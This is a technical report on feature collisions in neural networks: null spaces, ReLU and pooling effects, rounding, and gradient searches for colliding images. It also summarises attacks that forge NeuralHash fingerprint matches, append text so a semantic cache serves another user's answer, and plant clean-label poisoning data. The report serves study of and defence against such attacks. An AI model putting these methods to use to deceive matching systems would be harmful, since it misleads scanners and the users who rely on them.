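# Feature collisions in neural networks: when different inputs produce the same internal representation, and what this means for security

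## What is a feature collision?

A feature collision occurs when two different inputs to a neural network produce the same values at one of its layers. The rest of the network's computation depends only on those values, so the output is the same for both inputs. A collision between two photographs of the same cat is harmless. A collision between a holiday snapshot and an image that a photo service is trying to block may cause harm.

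Collisions matter for security because many systems compare inputs by their features rather than directly. Photo services check uploads against fingerprints of known illegal images, and some AI services reuse a stored answer when a new question has nearly the same features as an old one. Someone who can produce collisions can try to make such a system match two unrelated inputs. However, knowing that a collision exists does not mean that someone can find it, and many collisions are useless.

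### Layers and exact collisions

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and outputs another list. Each later layer takes the previous layer's list and outputs a new one. The list a layer outputs for a given input is that input's features at that layer, also called activations. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer outputs one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score.

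Write Lₖ for the k-th layer and fₖ(x) for the features of input x at that layer, so that fₖ(x) = Lₖ(fₖ₋₁(x)), starting from f₀(x) = x. Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, define a collision at layer k as a pair of inputs x₁ ≠ x₂ with

fₖ(x₁) = fₖ(x₂).

As a toy case, suppose a layer receives two pixel values and outputs only their sum. Then (3, 5) and (4, 4) both give 8, and the later layers receive the 8 and nothing else. That is why an exact collision carries through to every later layer:

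fₖ₊₁(x₁) = Lₖ₊₁(fₖ(x₁)) = Lₖ₊₁(fₖ(x₂)) = fₖ₊₁(x₂).

If two inputs have the same features at layer k, they also produce the same values at every later layer, including the output, provided two conditions hold. First, the later layers must be deterministic, meaning that a layer given the same numbers always returns the same numbers. Second, the features at layer k must include everything that the later layers receive. Many modern networks have shortcuts that carry earlier values past a layer, and in those networks the carried values must match too.

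A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output, so a network has exact collisions at layer k precisely when fₖ is not injective. The preimage of some features is the set of all inputs that produce them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish three kinds of preimage: inputs with the same features at some layer, inputs with the same final scores, and inputs with the same answer. Each set contains the one before it. Two cat pictures can both get the answer "cat" from different scores, in which case they don't collide at any layer. A matching answer is therefore weak evidence of a feature collision, and a claim of a collision means little unless the layer is specified.

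Computers round numbers, so Ozbulak and colleagues describe their collisions as exact in theory and exact up to rounding in practice. They computed input directions that the first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, should map to zero. When they fed these directions to the network, the largest resulting values were around 10⁻¹⁴ instead of zero.

### Approximate collisions

Most attacks need only an approximate collision, which is a pair of different inputs whose features lie within a stated distance δ of each other: ‖fₖ(x₁) − fₖ(x₂)‖ ≤ δ. The choice of δ depends on the scale of the features, which may run to thousands at one layer and stay below one at another. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) stopped their search once the features of two images were less than 3 units apart, a threshold they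 based on the smallest such distance between any two of their training images.

Deployed systems usually treat two inputs as matching when their similarity reaches a threshold. For example, a semantic cache stores a language model's answers for reuse and turns each question into an embedding (a vector of features meant for comparison). *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two questions as matching when the similarity of their embeddings is at or above a threshold τ. Other systems first reduce the embedding to a few bits. Apple's NeuralHash, an image fingerprint, computes 128 features and converts them into 96 bits, each recording which side of a dividing plane the features lie on. Two images with different features can therefore have identical fingerprints, which makes them an exact collision at the fingerprint but only an approximate one at the layer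 before it.

Threshold matching may also let an attacker create one input that matches two unrelated inputs, A and C. If a match required identical features, one input could match both only if A and C also matched each other. With a threshold, the attacker's input can lie between A and C in feature space, close enough to match both even though A and C are too far apart to match each other.

The propagation argument fails for approximate collisions because later layers can amplify a small difference. If those layers stretch distances by at most a factor K, two representations that are δ apart end up at most Kδ apart, but K can be very large. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured this in two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They changed the vectors that represent a prompt by tiny amounts and tracked the difference through the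 layers. Either rounding in the early layers erased the difference, leaving the output identical to the last bit, or the layers amplified it, in some cases more than a millionfold.

A very small difference can still be small after growing a millionfold. Across the four combinations of model and prompt set, the largest drift in the final features ranged from about 10⁻⁴ to just over 10⁻². Drift of that size matters mainly when two candidate next words have almost equal scores. Islam and colleagues deliberately set up one such near-tie and found that steps of 10⁻¹⁰ changed the top-scoring word between roughly 16% of neighbouring test points. They changed the vectors directly, which a user typing words cannot do, so the experiment shows that near-collisions can separate again but doesn't measure how often this happens with real prompts. Caches and image fingerprints compare the features without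 passing them through later layers that could separate the inputs.

### What the attacker must achieve, and with what knowledge

Cryptographers have studied collisions for decades in hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string. There are more possible files than strings, so some files must produce the same string, but a good hash function makes these collisions infeasible to find. *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) sets out the standard versions of the problem, two of which carry over directly to neural networks. Attacks on deployed systems usually need a third, more demanding version.

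- *Collision finding:* find any two different inputs with the same features. The attacker chooses both.
- *Second preimage:* given an input fixed in advance, find a different input with the same features.
- *Constrained match:* match a fixed target with an input that also meets some further condition. It has to look like an innocent photograph, say, or read as fluent text, or carry a message of the attacker's choosing.

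Each task on the list is at least as hard as the one before it. A constrained match against a known input is already a second preimage, and anyone who can find second preimages can produce a colliding pair by picking the first input at random. But someone who can find colliding pairs cannot necessarily find second preimages. For an n-bit hash with evenly spread values, guessing takes about 2^(n/2) tries to find a colliding pair and about 2^n to match one fixed value. With 96 bits, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ tries against 8 × 10²⁸. An attacker who has a neural network's weights can do better than guessing by calculating which small changes to an input bring its features closer to the target, but finding a pair can still be easier than finding a second preimage. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses one type of network for which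 there is evidence that second preimages are hard to find in some settings, and notes that pairs may still be easy to find when the attacker controls both inputs.

The cryptographic definition of collision resistance does not directly fit a trained network. Rogaway and Shrimpton observe that for any fixed function with more possible inputs than outputs, there is an efficient program that outputs a collision, because a colliding pair can be written into the program. The program exists even if nobody knows how to write it, so cryptographers define collision resistance for a function drawn at random from a large family. A trained, released network is one fixed function. The practical question is whether anyone has a method that finds collisions in it with a feasible amount of computation.

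How useful a collision is to an attacker depends on the system. Two patterns of static that share features are of little use if neither resembles anything in a database. A pair in which the attacker chooses both inputs becomes useful when the attacker can get one approved and later substitute the other. To trigger a false alarm in an image scanner, the attacker has to match a fingerprint on the scanner's list, and the image should look ordinary enough for people to keep and share it. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuralHash this way. They altered photographs until the fingerprint matched a chosen one, and their search penalized visible damage. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method against caches. They kept an instruction of the attacker's choice and searched for text to append until the whole matched another user's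 question, penalizing text that read unnaturally.

Papers on images use "collision" and "preimage" loosely. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) uses "collision attack" when the attacker starts from a given hash value, though it acknowledges that cryptographers call this a preimage attack. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning files on people's own devices, uses "second preimage" when the attacker starts from an existing image. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) uses "targeted second pre-image" for imperceptibly changing a harmless image until it matches a harmful one, or the reverse. A collision reported in a paper about image fingerprints is usually a match with a fixed target, which is a stronger result than a cryptographer would assume from the word.

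Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the responses. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge and might know the network's design but not its weights, or its weights but not its training data. Attackers can sometimes get the weights from a product. NeuralHash, for example, was built to run on users' own devices, and Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac. An attacker without the weights can prepare an input on a similar public model, and it may also work on the target. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker without this access, who sees neither the embeddings nor the threshold and infers from the content and speed of the replies whether the cache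 has found a match.

### Wanted and harmful collisions

Collisions are not in themselves a defect, because many systems need them to work. A good classifier must give the same answer for a cat in sunlight and a cat in shade, and the simplest way to do so is to discard the lighting at some stage. Image fingerprints are designed to match even after an image is resized or recompressed. A semantic cache saves money only when differently worded versions of one question match. Cryptographic hashes are designed to do the opposite, so that changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole output. Because these aims conflict, Zhang and colleagues argue that a cache cannot both match loosely and protect strongly against collisions.

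A collision is harmful when it erases a difference that matters to the task. Jacobsen and colleagues define such differences using an oracle, a stand-in for the correct judgement that in practice is usually a person. A change to an input is a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same and semantic if the label changes. Designers want collisions across nuisance changes, but a collision across a semantic change is an error for at least one of the two inputs. Which changes are semantic depends on the task. Two different tabby cats can acceptably collide in a program that sorts pets by species, but not in one that opens a cat flap for a particular cat.

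Most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, has dealt with the opposite of this error. In these sensitivity-based examples, a change that people consider irrelevant alters the model's answer. NIST describes a road sign with black and white stickers that a driver still reads correctly but an image classifier does not. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the meaning changes but the model's answer does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while overly invariant classifiers still label it 3, which would be the wrong amount on a cheque.

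The same picture can be an example of both failures, because Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish them by the choice of reference point. Suppose a classifier labels an altered cat photograph "dog". This is a failure of sensitivity relative to the original photograph, because the classifier's answer has changed but the content hasn't. It is also a failure of invariance relative to a photograph of a dog, since the classifier gives the same answer for two pictures with different content.

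Not every invariance-based example is a feature collision. Tramèr and colleagues require only that the final answer stays the same, so they have to limit the size of the change. Otherwise, any 8 that the classifier misreads as a 3 would count. Jacobsen and colleagues allow changes of any size, but their definition can also require the features at a chosen layer to match. A harmful exact collision meets this much stricter requirement, whereas an ordinary misread 8 would hardly ever have the same full list of features as a 3.

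### Other things called collisions

In this report, a "feature collision" means that different inputs share features. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) used the term this way in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, taking the word "collision" from hashing. The term already had another meaning in work on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data. Shafahi and colleagues use it for an image that is close to one example in its features and to a different example in its pixels. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that their colliding inputs, by contrast, need to be close only in features and may look like anything.

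A third sense concerns weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues define a collision as two different sets of weights that give the same labels to every item in a dataset. Their 2026 paper is about colliding inputs. Both papers use the formula φ(Ax), which multiplies a list x of plus and minus ones by a table of numbers A, then applies a function φ to each result. In the earlier paper, A holds the data and x the weights, while in the later one A holds the weights and x is the input. The two problems are therefore mathematically the same for a one-layer network, but a collision between weights doesn't give an attacker two images or prompts that a deployed system would confuse.

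## Which parts of a network send different inputs to the same features?

Almost every kind of layer can give the same output for different inputs. A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs does this whatever its weights are, while a ReLU does it only where it receives negative values. But two sets of values that collide inside a network lead to a collision between two images only if the earlier layers can produce both sets from images that somebody could submit.

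### Linear layers

A linear layer takes a list x of q numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights W and adds a fixed list b. The result, Wx + b, has p numbers. If a direction v satisfies Wv = 0, adding v to the input does not change the output:

W(x + v) + b = Wx + Wv + b = Wx + b.

These directions form the null space, or kernel, of W. For the toy layer that adds two pixels, the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1), because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

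The rank-nullity theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, gives the size of the null space:

rank(W) + dim ker(W) = q.

The rank of W is the number of independent directions in the output. It cannot exceed p, so the null space has at least q − p dimensions, and more if some rows of W are combinations of other rows. Whenever p < q, every input to the layer collides with infinitely many others, whatever the weights or activation function. The network's output then does not depend on the part of an input that lies in the null space. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring that part separately to flag unusual inputs.

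If the layer is the first in the network, x is the image itself and x + v is a colliding image. The clearest example is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches and passes each one through the same linear layer. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch has 768 numbers, which the first layer turns into 192. The theorem guarantees at least 768 − 192 = 576 null directions, and Ozbulak and colleagues found exactly 576 in the trained weights.

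A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 196 such patches. They share no pixels, so an attacker can change each patch independently, and the null space for the whole image has 196 × 576 = 112,896 dimensions. The image has 150,528 pixel values, so three quarters of the dimensions in which it can vary have no effect on anything DeiT-Tiny computes. The network also adds position information to each patch, but it adds the same numbers to both images.

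Larger models of the same type can have far fewer null directions. A similar count in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows that patch size matters as much as model size.

| Model | Patch size | Numbers in | Numbers out | Null directions per patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 (Ozbulak and colleagues) |
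| DeiT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 1 (Ozbulak and colleagues) |
| ViT-Base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 13 (Ozbulak and colleagues), 2 (Liu and colleagues) |
| ViT-Base | 8 × 8 | 192 | 768 | 0 (Liu and colleagues) |
| ViT-Large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 (both) |
| ViT-Large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 (Liu and colleagues) |

ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches has as many outputs as inputs, so the theorem guarantees no null directions. The two papers found 13 and 2. Even 13 per patch amounts to only 2,548 dimensions over the whole image, or 1.7% of the total. The counts probably differ because of how software computes them. It treats a direction as null when W shrinks it below some tolerance, so the count for a square matrix depends on the tolerance and on which trained copy of the model is used.

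Large square layers tend to have directions that are almost null. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues show that the smallest factor by which a random square matrix stretches any direction shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows. For a 768 × 768 matrix of standard random numbers, the smallest factor is typically a few hundredths and the largest about 55. Inputs that differ only along an almost null direction collide approximately. The effect depends on the matrix's shape. A random matrix that expands 768 numbers to 1,024 has a smallest factor of about 4, so none of its directions are almost null. Trained weights are not random, but the zero for ViT-Large with 16 × 16 patches fits this pattern.

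### ReLU

A layer with no null space can still produce collisions if a ReLU follows it, because the ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Take a layer that computes Wx + b and then applies a ReLU, and call each of its outputs a unit. Li and colleagues fix a target input xᵗ and work out which other inputs x* give the same output. The conditions are:

- wᵢ·x* + bᵢ = wᵢ·xᵗ + bᵢ for every unit i that is positive on the target;
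- wᵢ·x* + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every other unit.

Here wᵢ is the row of W for unit i. A positive unit has to keep its exact value. A unit that outputs zero can have any zero or negative value before the ReLU.

Suppose the layer has d inputs, and N₊ of its units are positive on the target, with N₊ < d. Each equality removes at most one dimension, so the equalities leave a flat space (a line, a plane or something higher-dimensional) of at least d − N₊ dimensions. Each inequality either cuts away one side of that space or has no effect. Li and colleagues' proposition is that the colliding inputs form a convex polytope within this flat space, or fill the space if no inequality cuts anything away. A convex polytope is a flat-sided region, possibly infinite, that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

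For a small example, take two inputs and three units:

- x₁ + x₂
- x₁ − x₂ − 1
- −x₁ + x₂ − 1

At the point (1, 1), the units equal 2, −1 and −1, so the ReLU outputs (2, 0, 0). Only one unit is positive, so d − N₊ = 2 − 1 = 1 and the colliding points must lie on a line, x₁ + x₂ = 2. The other two units stay at or below zero when x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1. The layer therefore outputs (2, 0, 0) for every point on the segment from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Just past the end, at (1.6, 0.4), the second unit becomes positive and the output changes to (2, 0.2, 0). Before the ReLU, the layer maps two inputs to three outputs and has no null space, so the ReLU alone causes the collision.

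A target covered by the proposition may have no colliding partners. If we drop the two −1 terms from the example, the units at (1, 1) equal 2, 0 and 0. A collision then requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so x₁ must equal x₂, and only (1, 1) remains. The flat space still has one dimension, but the polytope inside it is a single point. This can only happen when some unit is exactly zero before the ReLU. If all the inactive units are strictly negative, the input can move slightly in every direction of the flat space without changing the features.

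In a narrow first layer, both the null space and ReLU cause collisions. Li and colleagues tested a network that takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and has 256 units in its first layer. Even when all 256 units are positive, the set of colliding inputs has at least 784 − 256 = 528 dimensions. If only 100 are positive, this minimum rises to 684.

In wide layers, the weights as well as the architecture determine whether different inputs produce the same features. Li and colleagues therefore go too far for these layers when they argue that the polytopes come from the architecture and that retraining on different data cannot in general remove them. For example, a ReLU layer with the two units x and −x loses no information, because the nonzero output gives the size of x and its position gives the sign. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a condition on the filters under which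 a convolutional layer with a ReLU is injective.

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with smoother functions, which reduces this kind of collision but doesn't always eliminate it. GELU, the usual choice in vision transformers, dips slightly below zero and then rises back towards it as the input becomes more negative, so −0.5 and roughly −1.05 both give about −0.154. Two different negative inputs to a GELU can therefore produce the same output, whereas a ReLU maps every negative input to zero.

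### Pooling, normalisation, saturation and rounding

Pooling layers replace a group of values with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so (2, 5, 9) and (−4, 5, 9) both give 9. Ozbulak and colleagues give a similar example in a 2022 version of their paper. Average pooling is a linear layer, and its null space contains every change that sums to zero within the group.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes a network in which max pooling produces exact collisions in ordinary use. PointNet classifies three-dimensional shapes from point clouds, the sets of surface points that a depth scanner records. It runs the same small network on every point to get K numbers per point, then keeps the largest value in each of the K positions across all points. These K maxima are the features of the whole cloud.

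Each maximum comes from a point in the cloud, so at most K points determine all the features, however many points the cloud contains. Qi and colleagues call these points the critical point set. Deleting any other point leaves the features unchanged, and so does adding a point if none of its K values exceeds the corresponding maximum. They prove that every cloud that contains the critical set, and whose other points all meet this condition, has exactly the same features.

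Suppose K = 2 and the small network outputs a point's two coordinates. The cloud (3, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2) has the features (3, 4), the maximum of each coordinate. Removing (2, 2) or adding (0, 3) leaves the features unchanged. These collisions are exact even on a real computer, because taking a maximum copies a number without rounding it.

Qi and colleagues use the theorem to explain why PointNet tolerates missing and stray points, so these collisions are mostly desirable. However, the added points can fill any part of the permitted region, so clouds with noticeably different outlines can also collide. The theorem covers the pooling step and what follows it. The complete network first aligns the cloud with a transformation that it computes from all the points, so a change to the cloud must also leave that transformation unchanged.

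Normalisation can also remove differences. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The lists (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Real software adds a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) still collide exactly, but the result for (10, 20, 30) differs by about 0.00001. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, uses a fixed mean and standard deviation after training, so different inputs normally keep different outputs.

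A saturating activation function flattens out for large inputs. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, so it is mathematically injective, and Li and colleagues expect only approximate collisions from it. On a computer, rounding makes some of these collisions exact. The sigmoid of 20 is about 0.999999998, which rounds to 1 in the common 32-bit format. The sigmoid of 30 also rounds to 1, so both inputs give the same output.

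Rounding can send different inputs to the same features at any layer. If a system stores features in steps of 0.1 to save memory, 0.12 and 0.14 both become 0.1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 significant binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216.

### Overlapping convolutions

The count used for vision transformers does not carry over directly to most convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to every window of an image. In the first layer of ResNet-50, each of 64 filters covers a window of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, and the window moves two pixels at a time. The filter matrix turns these 147 numbers into 64, so it has at least 83 null directions. Ozbulak and colleagues report 84, one more than the minimum, so one of the trained filters is a linear combination of the others, to within rounding. They report 83 for versions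 of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this filter matrix, which acts on one window, from the much larger matrix that maps the whole image to the layer's output. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) gives the larger matrix's dimensions. In ResNet-50, the 64 filters act at 112 × 112 positions and produce 802,816 numbers from 150,528 pixel values. Because the output has more than five times as many numbers as the input, the rank-nullity theorem doesn't guarantee that some different images produce the same output. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) rewrites a layer that moves in steps of s pixels as one that moves in single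 steps but has s² times as many input channels. In that form, ResNet-50's first layer has 12 new inputs and 64 outputs per position, which is the same expansion.

A null direction of a convolutional layer's filter matrix need not give a colliding image, because the filter's windows overlap. Suppose a row of three pixels has a zero added at each end, and a filter adds each pair of neighbouring values. The outputs are x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃ and x₃. The filter has the null direction (1, −1). Adding this to the first two pixels changes (5, 5, 5) into (6, 4, 5), and the outputs change from (5, 10, 10, 5) to (6, 10, 9, 5). The window that contains both changed pixels still gives 10, but the windows on either side contain only one of them and give different values. The layer is injective, because the outputs include x₁ and x₃, and subtracting x₁ from the second output gives x₂.

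For convolutions, Ozbulak and colleagues unfold the image into a table with one row for each window, then add the same null vector to every row, which leaves the outputs unchanged. In ResNet-50's first layer, however, the windows overlap, and a pixel away from the edge belongs to between 9 and 16 of them. A pixel in 12 windows has 12 entries in the table, and the altered table describes a real image only if all 12 change by the same amount. Because every window receives the same vector, that vector must repeat every two pixels across and down. Such a pattern has only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 free values but must satisfy the conditions set by all 64 filters. Unless the trained filters have some special relation to each other, only a pattern of zeros does. The 2022 version of the paper does say that it counts a convolution's input size after unfolding.

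Layers of this shape can be injective. Achour and colleagues prove that for almost all practical convolutional shapes, including this one, there are weights that preserve all the information, as long as the image wraps around at its edges. ResNet-50 pads the edges with zeros instead, but such weights exist there too, because 12 of the 64 filters can each copy one of the 12 new pixel values at every position. Neither argument shows whether the trained weights preserve the information.

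Ozbulak and colleagues show a distorted photograph and report that its ResNet-50 output is exactly the same as the original's. They also plot features of around 10⁻¹⁴ for inputs made from repeated null vectors. They don't explain in the article or its supplement how they handled the overlap, and the university repository entry lists a supplement but no code. The plot is puzzling because values stay near zero in later layers too. A standard ResNet-50 adds constants after its convolutions, so its later features should be well above zero even when the first layer outputs only zeros. The plot may instead show differences between two runs.

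The filter matrix has 84 null directions, but this does not establish that two images collide at ResNet-50's first layer. The same caution applies to AlexNet, an older classifier whose first filter matrix has 299 null directions, because that layer expands 150,528 numbers to 193,600. Settling the question would take fairly little computation. Achour and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the full set of stretch factors for layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. A year later, Senderovich and colleagues provided a method for images that wrap around at the edges. Their method splits the layer's enormous matrix into many small ones, which for ResNet-50 would have 64 rows and 12 columns each. Zero padding at the edges would still need separate treatment.

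### Null directions that no input can reach

Null directions are common in deeper layers. Ozbulak and colleagues found 40,701 of them in ResNet-50, spread across 36 of its weight matrices, about two thirds of the total. ViT-Large has 73,780, although its first layer has none. These totals are not counts of colliding images, because a deeper layer may never receive two inputs that differ along a null direction. For example, suppose a first layer turns a number x into the pair (x, x), and a second layer adds the two members. The second layer has the null direction (1, −1), but every pair it receives has equal members, so no two pairs differ in that direction. The whole network outputs 2x and has no collisions.

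The 2022 version of the paper stated that a single non-injective layer makes the entire network non-injective. The 2026 version guarantees this only for the first layer. For a later layer with incoming features v and a null direction φ, the result requires another network input to produce v + φ. Such an input exists for a small enough step along φ if the earlier layers can produce every set of features close to v.

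That condition fails after a layer that expands the data. The output of ResNet-50's first layer has 802,816 numbers, but the input image has only 150,528. The features that images can produce therefore fill only a small part of the feature space, and a step along φ will usually lead to features that no image produces.

Shortcuts also make collisions harder to produce. A transformer block typically outputs x + g(x), where g is the block's calculation. Even if g(x + φ) = g(x), the output changes by φ. Liu and colleagues studied attention layers, the part of a transformer that mixes information between patches. They prove that if the weights meet certain conditions, one can add some fixed change to any input of the attention layer without altering its result. In an actual vision transformer, the shortcut carries the change past the attention layer, so the theorem alone does not establish a collision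 in the full network.

Collisions must still appear somewhere in a network that turns a large image into a short list of scores. Ozbulak and colleagues cite Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, which implies that a continuous function cannot map a space into one with fewer dimensions without sending some different points to the same place. Exact collisions must therefore begin by the point where the network holds fewer numbers than the image. DeiT-Tiny reaches that point at its first layer, and ResNet-50 reaches it by its last group of convolutional layers, which outputs 100,352 numbers compared with the image's 150,528. ViT-Large with 16 × 16 patches keeps more numbers than the image contains until its final step, where it classifies the image using a single vector of 1,024 numbers. ReLUs and pooling may cause collisions much earlier in ResNet-50, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that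 and, unlike a null space, it doesn't provide a way to find them.

### Pixel limits and computer arithmetic

The theorems above let a pixel take any real value, but in a typical image file each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Even if fractions were allowed, these limits could remove some collisions. For example, a layer that adds two pixels has the null direction (1, −1), but a pair of white pixels collides with no other pair because (255, 255) is the only permitted pair with a sum of 510. When every pixel lies strictly between the limits, a small enough step along any null direction stays within them. Larger steps eventually exceed the limits, and cutting off the excess generally breaks the collision. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues show null vectors multiplied by factors in the thousands, but they do not say how they handled values outside the normal range.

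Exact collisions are rarer when pixels must be whole numbers. A layer that computes x₁ − 0.3x₂ has the null direction (3, 10), so the pixel pairs (100, 100) and (103, 110) collide exactly. If the weight were 0.3017 instead, the smallest whole-number null direction would be (3017, 10000), which is far outside the range of a pixel, so no two 8-bit pairs would collide exactly. Some pairs would still nearly collide, since moving by (35, 116) changes the output by only 0.0028. An attacker who computes a colliding image and saves it in an ordinary file will normally get only an approximate collision, because saving rounds the pixels. For a patch of 768 numbers, rounding shifts the patch by a distance of about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and most of that shift will fall outside the null space unless the null space is very large.

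Floating-point arithmetic, which approximates real numbers, adds an error even before anyone saves the image. In the 2022 version of their paper, Ozbulak and colleagues put the leftover output from a computed null vector at up to about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic. Errors that small rarely matter for classification, but a system that compares features bit by bit would treat the two images as different.

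Finite precision also guarantees some exact collisions, regardless of null spaces. A 224 × 224 colour image with 8-bit channels takes up 1,204,224 bits, while a classifier with 1,000 categories and 32-bit scores outputs 32,000 bits. As with hash functions, many images must therefore produce exactly the same output. At the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, a patch takes up 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. Its 192 outputs take up 3,072 bits in a 16-bit format, so exact collisions must exist. In a 32-bit format, the outputs also take up 6,144 bits, so comparing sizes doesn't show whether there are collisions.

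Two photographs collide at DeiT-Tiny's first layer only if all 37,632 outputs match, which requires the entire difference between the pictures to lie in the null space. Unrelated photographs also differ in the remaining dimensions, so they don't collide there. Ozbulak and colleagues note that collisions could arise without an attacker, but they leave open how often this happens.

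## How are colliding images found, and how different do they look?

Most methods for constructing colliding images use two pictures, A and B, and search for a new image that has the features of A but looks like B. How different the new image looks from A therefore depends mostly on the choice of B, which can be another photograph or random static.

Suppose the toy layer that adds two pixels receives two inputs, A = (3, 5), which gives 8, and B = (10, 2), which gives 12. The pair closest to B that gives 8 is (8, 0). It has the same sum as A and the same difference between its pixels as B. Several of the methods below find this pair in different ways.

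### Matching features by gradient descent

The most general method needs only the network's weights. To find a collision, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels using gradients, which measure how much some quantity would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for an image x that makes

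‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(A)‖²

as small as possible, while every colour value of x stays within δ of its value in B. In the toy case, the squared error (x₁ + x₂ − 8)² falls fastest when both pixels fall by the same amount, so a search that starts at (10, 2) ends at (8, 0).

Most of their tests used δ = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which they considered an almost invisible change. They took 100 random pairs of photographs and matched features at a late layer of Caffenet, an early image classifier. Caffenet assigned 95 of the resulting images to A's class and none to B's. On five other networks of the same period, 97% to 100% of the images were assigned to A's class.

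Sabour and colleagues also compared the features themselves. The three photographs closest in features to the constructed image were also the three closest to A for 71% of the pairs on Caffenet and for 91% on a network trained to recognise scenes. In a larger test with more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the constructed images had features closer to B's than is typical for two pictures of B's class. By two geometric measures, the constructed images' features also resembled those of ordinary photographs similar to A, so a defender who looks for odd features could easily miss these images.

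The matches are approximate, and they are worse in layers closer to the input. For early layers, the search needed a larger δ, and the changes became visible. The collisions also depend on the network's particular weights. On average, 54% of the images made for one network were misclassified by another, but the second network usually didn't assign them to A's class.

Similar pairs exist for vision transformers. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that every image tested could be paired with a very different picture that has an almost identical embedding, and with one that looks the same but has a very different embedding.

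### Finding a region of colliding images

Li and colleagues looked for whole regions of colliding images. For a layer with ReLUs, the inputs that collide with A form a convex polytope, so averaging a few of its corners produces more colliding inputs.

To find a corner, Li and colleagues choose one unit i that is inactive on A, meaning that the ReLU outputs zero for it. Write zⱼ(x) for the value of unit j before the ReLU. They then minimise a weighted sum of two terms:

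- ½ Σ (zⱼ(x) − zⱼ(A))², summed over the units that are active on A;
- zᵢ(x) + Σ |zⱼ(x)|, summed over the other inactive units.

The first term keeps the active units at their values on A. The second makes unit i as negative as possible, which the ReLU still outputs as zero, and keeps the other inactive units near zero. Choosing a different i leads to a different corner.

In the earlier example with the units x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ − 1 and −x₁ + x₂ − 1, the inputs that collide with (1, 1) lie on the segment from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Making the third unit as negative as possible along this segment leads to (1.5, 0.5), where the units equal 2, 0 and −2 and the ReLU still outputs (2, 0, 0). Doing the same with the second unit leads to (0.5, 1.5).

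Li and colleagues (2019) first tested a small network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 96.64% accuracy. They ran one search from A, a picture of a 7, and another from a picture of a different digit, and found five corners each time. They then drew 2,000 random mixtures of the corners from each region. The network classified every mixture as a 7, with a confidence that rounded to 1.0.

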